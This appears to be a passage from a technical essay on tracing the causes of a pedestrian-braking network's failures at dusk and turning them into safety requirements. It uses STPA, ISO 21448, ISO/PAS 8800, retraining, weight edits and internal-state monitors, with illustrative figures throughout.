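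Counting is a better way to find a gap in the training data. Hawkins (2025) works through the example of a stop sign detector in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*. The developers analyze the training data and find too few images with heavy rain, so they add synthetic ones. To find this gap, they need a list of conditions to count but no access to the network's internals.

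The list has to contain the right conditions, though. Hawkins' simplified list has three levels of ambient light (normal, bright and dark), so a training set with thousands of midnight images and none at dusk could pass. A team can't simply add more levels to every condition, because the list is already long. It has four levels each of rain, fog and glare, and three each of light, obscuration and damage, which make 4³ × 3³ = 1,728 combinations. With 43 types of sign, that is 74,304 cases for about 52,000 images, before removing the combinations that can't occur.

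The work inside the network helps the team choose what to measure here. If the tests showed that the pedestrian state depends on contrast with the background, the team should count images by contrast and needn't add finer levels of ambient light. Counting by contrast would also cover a dark coat on a grey afternoon, which any list of light levels would miss.

To confirm the link, the team can add 5,000 dusk images to one copy of the training set and 5,000 more noon images to another. It then trains several networks on each copy and measures the pedestrian state in all of them. If only the networks trained on extra dusk images have a strong state, the shortage of dusk images was a cause. The OpenAI study of malicious answers had this kind of evidence because the researchers varied the share of bad examples, but they had chosen the data themselves. None of the driving studies in the earlier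 sections traced an internal state to particular training images, so the evidence for this link is weaker than the evidence that internal states affect commands.

### Six kinds of requirement

| Requirement | Does it depend on the right internal cause? | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| New data and retraining | Partly, because the cause determines which images to collect | Changes the whole network |
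| A different architecture, such as a smaller stride | Yes | Needs new training and more computation |
| An edit to weights or activations | Yes, more than any other | May work only on the cases tested |
| A monitor that reads internal states | Yes | Can't detect what the network itself has missed |
| A limit on operating conditions | No | The car is less useful |
| An independent safeguard | Only for the situations it must cover | Has unsafe control actions of its own |

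New data is the natural repair for network A. The requirement still has to say what the retrained network must achieve, and averages are a poor way to say it. One of Hawkins' safety requirements is that the detector finds stop signs in 95% of frames within 80 metres. If dusk made up less than 5% of the frames, a detector could meet that requirement and miss every sign at dusk. Hawkins deals with this by adding a second requirement, that the detector keeps up its performance across all the listed conditions. For the braking network, a usable version might be: "The network shall brake for at least 98% of pedestrians at 30 metres who are between 10% and 20% brighter or darker than the background." (The figures are again illustrative.)

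An edit is much quicker than retraining. At dusk, network A brakes only if its "brake" score exceeds 1.9, which requires a pedestrian state above 0.42. Suppose the sum before f is −0.1 for a faint pedestrian and −0.3 for a typical shadow. An engineer who adds 0.6 to the unit's bias raises these sums to 0.5 and 0.3. The scores become 2.05 and 1.67, so the car brakes for the pedestrian but not for the shadow. However, it now also brakes for a darker shadow with a sum of −0.1. The edit raises every sum by the same amount, so it makes the car brake more readily without making the network better at distinguishing people from shadows.

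The edits to real networks described earlier had drawbacks too. Removing three features improved Motzkus and Bernhard's driving model overall but slowed the car, and the neurons Yavuz selected had weaker effects on new riddles. Neither study shows an edit that fixed a safety fault and survived a later round of training. An edit is therefore best used to test the cause, or as a stopgap while the team retrains.

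Operating limits and independent safeguards require the least knowledge of the network, so the rule for opening the network puts them first. A limit works better if the car enforces it. In Hawkins' example, a separate step before the network can reject images that are too dark or noisy, which can put the vehicle into a safe state. The braking network could have a similar check on contrast, but a pedestrian's contrast is hard to measure before the pedestrian has been detected. Checking overall brightness would be easier but cruder.

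These requirements are also useful at different times. The dusk limit doesn't depend on the diagnosis, so a sensible plan is to impose it on the car immediately, then collect the images, retrain the network, and lift the limit only when the new network has passed its dusk tests.

### A monitor is a new sensor

A monitor that reads internal states leaves the network unchanged and can warn another controller before the car acts, but its ability to detect a fault depends on the fault. In network B, the pedestrian state is 1 and the network doesn't brake, so a monitor can sound an alarm whenever the state and the braking output don't match. In network A, the pedestrian state is 0, as it is on an empty road, so a monitor that reads only this state can't distinguish a missed pedestrian from no pedestrian. It would also need some trace of the pedestrian in an earlier layer or a second sensor, and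 the second sensor would make it an independent safeguard.

The robot monitor from Ahmed and colleagues caught 99% of simulated failures and raised false alarms in 3% of successful attempts, which would be excellent if failures were common. If only one braking decision in 10,000 is a failure, the same rates give about 300 false alarms for each real one, and a car that brakes for all of them is dangerous. Internal monitors may be more useful in development, where a false alarm takes up only a few minutes of an engineer's time and where the "toxic persona" feature served as an early warning.

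In STPA terms, a monitor adds a sensor and a feedback path to the control structure. The team should ask the same questions about it that they would ask about a wheel-speed sensor.

| Problem with the feedback | How it could happen | Requirement it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Missing | The monitor covers pedestrians and nobody built one for cyclists | List the hazards that each monitor covers |
| Wrong | Retraining moves the pedestrian state to other activations, and the old probe reads noise | Refit and retest the probe before every release |
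| Late | The state becomes strong only in the last second, as Jeon and colleagues found before simulated crashes | Set a maximum time from image to alarm |
| Misread | The brake controller takes "no alarm" to mean "the road is clear" | Define what the absence of an alarm means |

Delay matters because a car at 50 kilometres an hour covers about 7 metres in half a second. Misreading often involves people. In *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025) used STPA, with help from a language model, to design safeguards for an app that recommends hiking trails. One safeguard was a dashboard with automatic alerts, but when they analysed the design, they found that nothing ensured an operator would check the dashboard regularly, notice a problem, or keep paying attention after too many notifications.

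A monitor's records can also supply the feedback that the data team lacked. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) proposes a monitor that puts the vehicle into a safe state when the AI component fails, and logs each violation so that developers can improve the model or its safety specification. Kou and colleagues are more specific about how to handle the findings. They send problems with planned paths to the people who maintain the test scenarios and perception defects to those who design and train the model, and they recalibrate the sensors when readings of the car's own motion are odd. For the braking network, saving every image in which the second brake stopped the car and the network didn't would probably be more useful than any internal monitor, because those images belong in the next training set.

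### What the vehicle standards ask about causes

Two documents from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) address this problem for cars. *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), or ISO 21448, covers harm from systems in which nothing has broken. It attributes such harm to functional insufficiencies: gaps in the specification or limits in what the technology can do. A triggering condition activates the insufficiency. In ISO's example, an emergency braking system misidentifies a road sign as a vehicle and stops the car on a motorway. The insufficiency is the system's inaccurate perception, and the triggering condition is the set of circumstances that led to the error.

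The dusk case fits this scheme easily. Low contrast is the triggering condition, the weak pedestrian state is a limit of the technology, and a collection plan without dusk is arguably a gap in the specification. Like AV-SLAF, the scheme pairs a permanent weakness with the condition that exposes it, but it doesn't require analysts to locate the weakness within the algorithm. "Misclassification by algorithm" is a good enough description for ISO's example, but it is about as informative as "flawed process model", which the Handbook tells analysts not to stop at.

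ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), extends the older standard to AI. It proposes a causal model of where an AI system's insufficiencies come from and uses it to derive safety requirements. It has a section on "root cause classes" and an annex with an example of STPA, but it leaves hazard analysis itself to the safety work on the whole vehicle. ISO also says it does not focus on the details of particular methods such as deep neural networks.

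According to Hawkins's restatement of its requirements, each refined safety requirement must trace either to the requirements, assumptions or critical scenarios that came from the wider system, or to the possible influences and root causes behind an insufficiency. A team can therefore comply without naming an internal cause. The requirements for datasets are stricter, and developers must look for insufficiencies, their root causes and their potential to violate a safety requirement. The clause that comes closest to requiring analysis of the network's internals calls for a safety analysis of the system's outputs and, "where reasonably practicable", of its architectural elements.

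A manufacturer could satisfy both documents by tracing the missed pedestrians to the shortage of dusk images, the collection plan and the missing feedback, without mentioning the pedestrian state. That seems reasonable given how uncertain the internal evidence still is. ISO lists both documents as due for revision, so their requirements may change.

### Checks for a reviewer

When an analysis includes an internal cause, such as "the pedestrian state is weak at low contrast", a reviewer can test it with three questions.

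1. **Did the team test the cause?** A probe reading isn't enough. The reviewer should find an intervention that changed the command, results for each pair of images, a control change that had little effect, and pairs that the team hadn't used to find the state. Each link to the data or the organisation needs separate evidence, such as a count, a comparison of retrained networks or the collection plan itself.
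2. **Does the cause lead to a requirement?** Somebody must be able to carry it out and somebody else must be able to check it. If the requirement would be the same without the internal cause, the team can delete the cause from the argument, and the safety case no longer depends on a disputed method.
3. **Does the repair hold after retraining?** The team should train the repaired network several times from different starting weights. If three versions miss 1, 2 and 7 pedestrians in 100, the average looks acceptable, but the company will release one network and not the average.

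Passing the third check takes more images than teams may expect. To show with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than 2% of faint pedestrians, the network has to brake for 149 of them without a miss, since 0.98¹⁴⁹ is just under 0.05. The eight pedestrians from the original failure don't count if the team used them for retraining. In Hawkins' example, people who took no part in development assemble the final test images, which also helps avoid testing only the cases the developers thought to collect.

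The reviewer should also ask why the analysis stopped where it did. Thomas warns in his slides that an accident always has additional factors, some of which nobody ever identifies, so a team can't wait until it has found them all. Even for the hiking app, Hong and colleagues started with 1,159 hazards, which they merged into 50. Tracing a cause further into the network stops being worthwhile when a more detailed description of the fault wouldn't change the requirement.

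The analyst stops tracing causes back through the organisation at the system boundary, beyond which the people responsible can't change anything. The data team may have lacked dusk images because the company had promised a launch date, and its managers can move that date. If the company had set the date to match a competitor's, the managers can't change the competitor's plans, but they can still require that no launch date overrides a failed dusk test.
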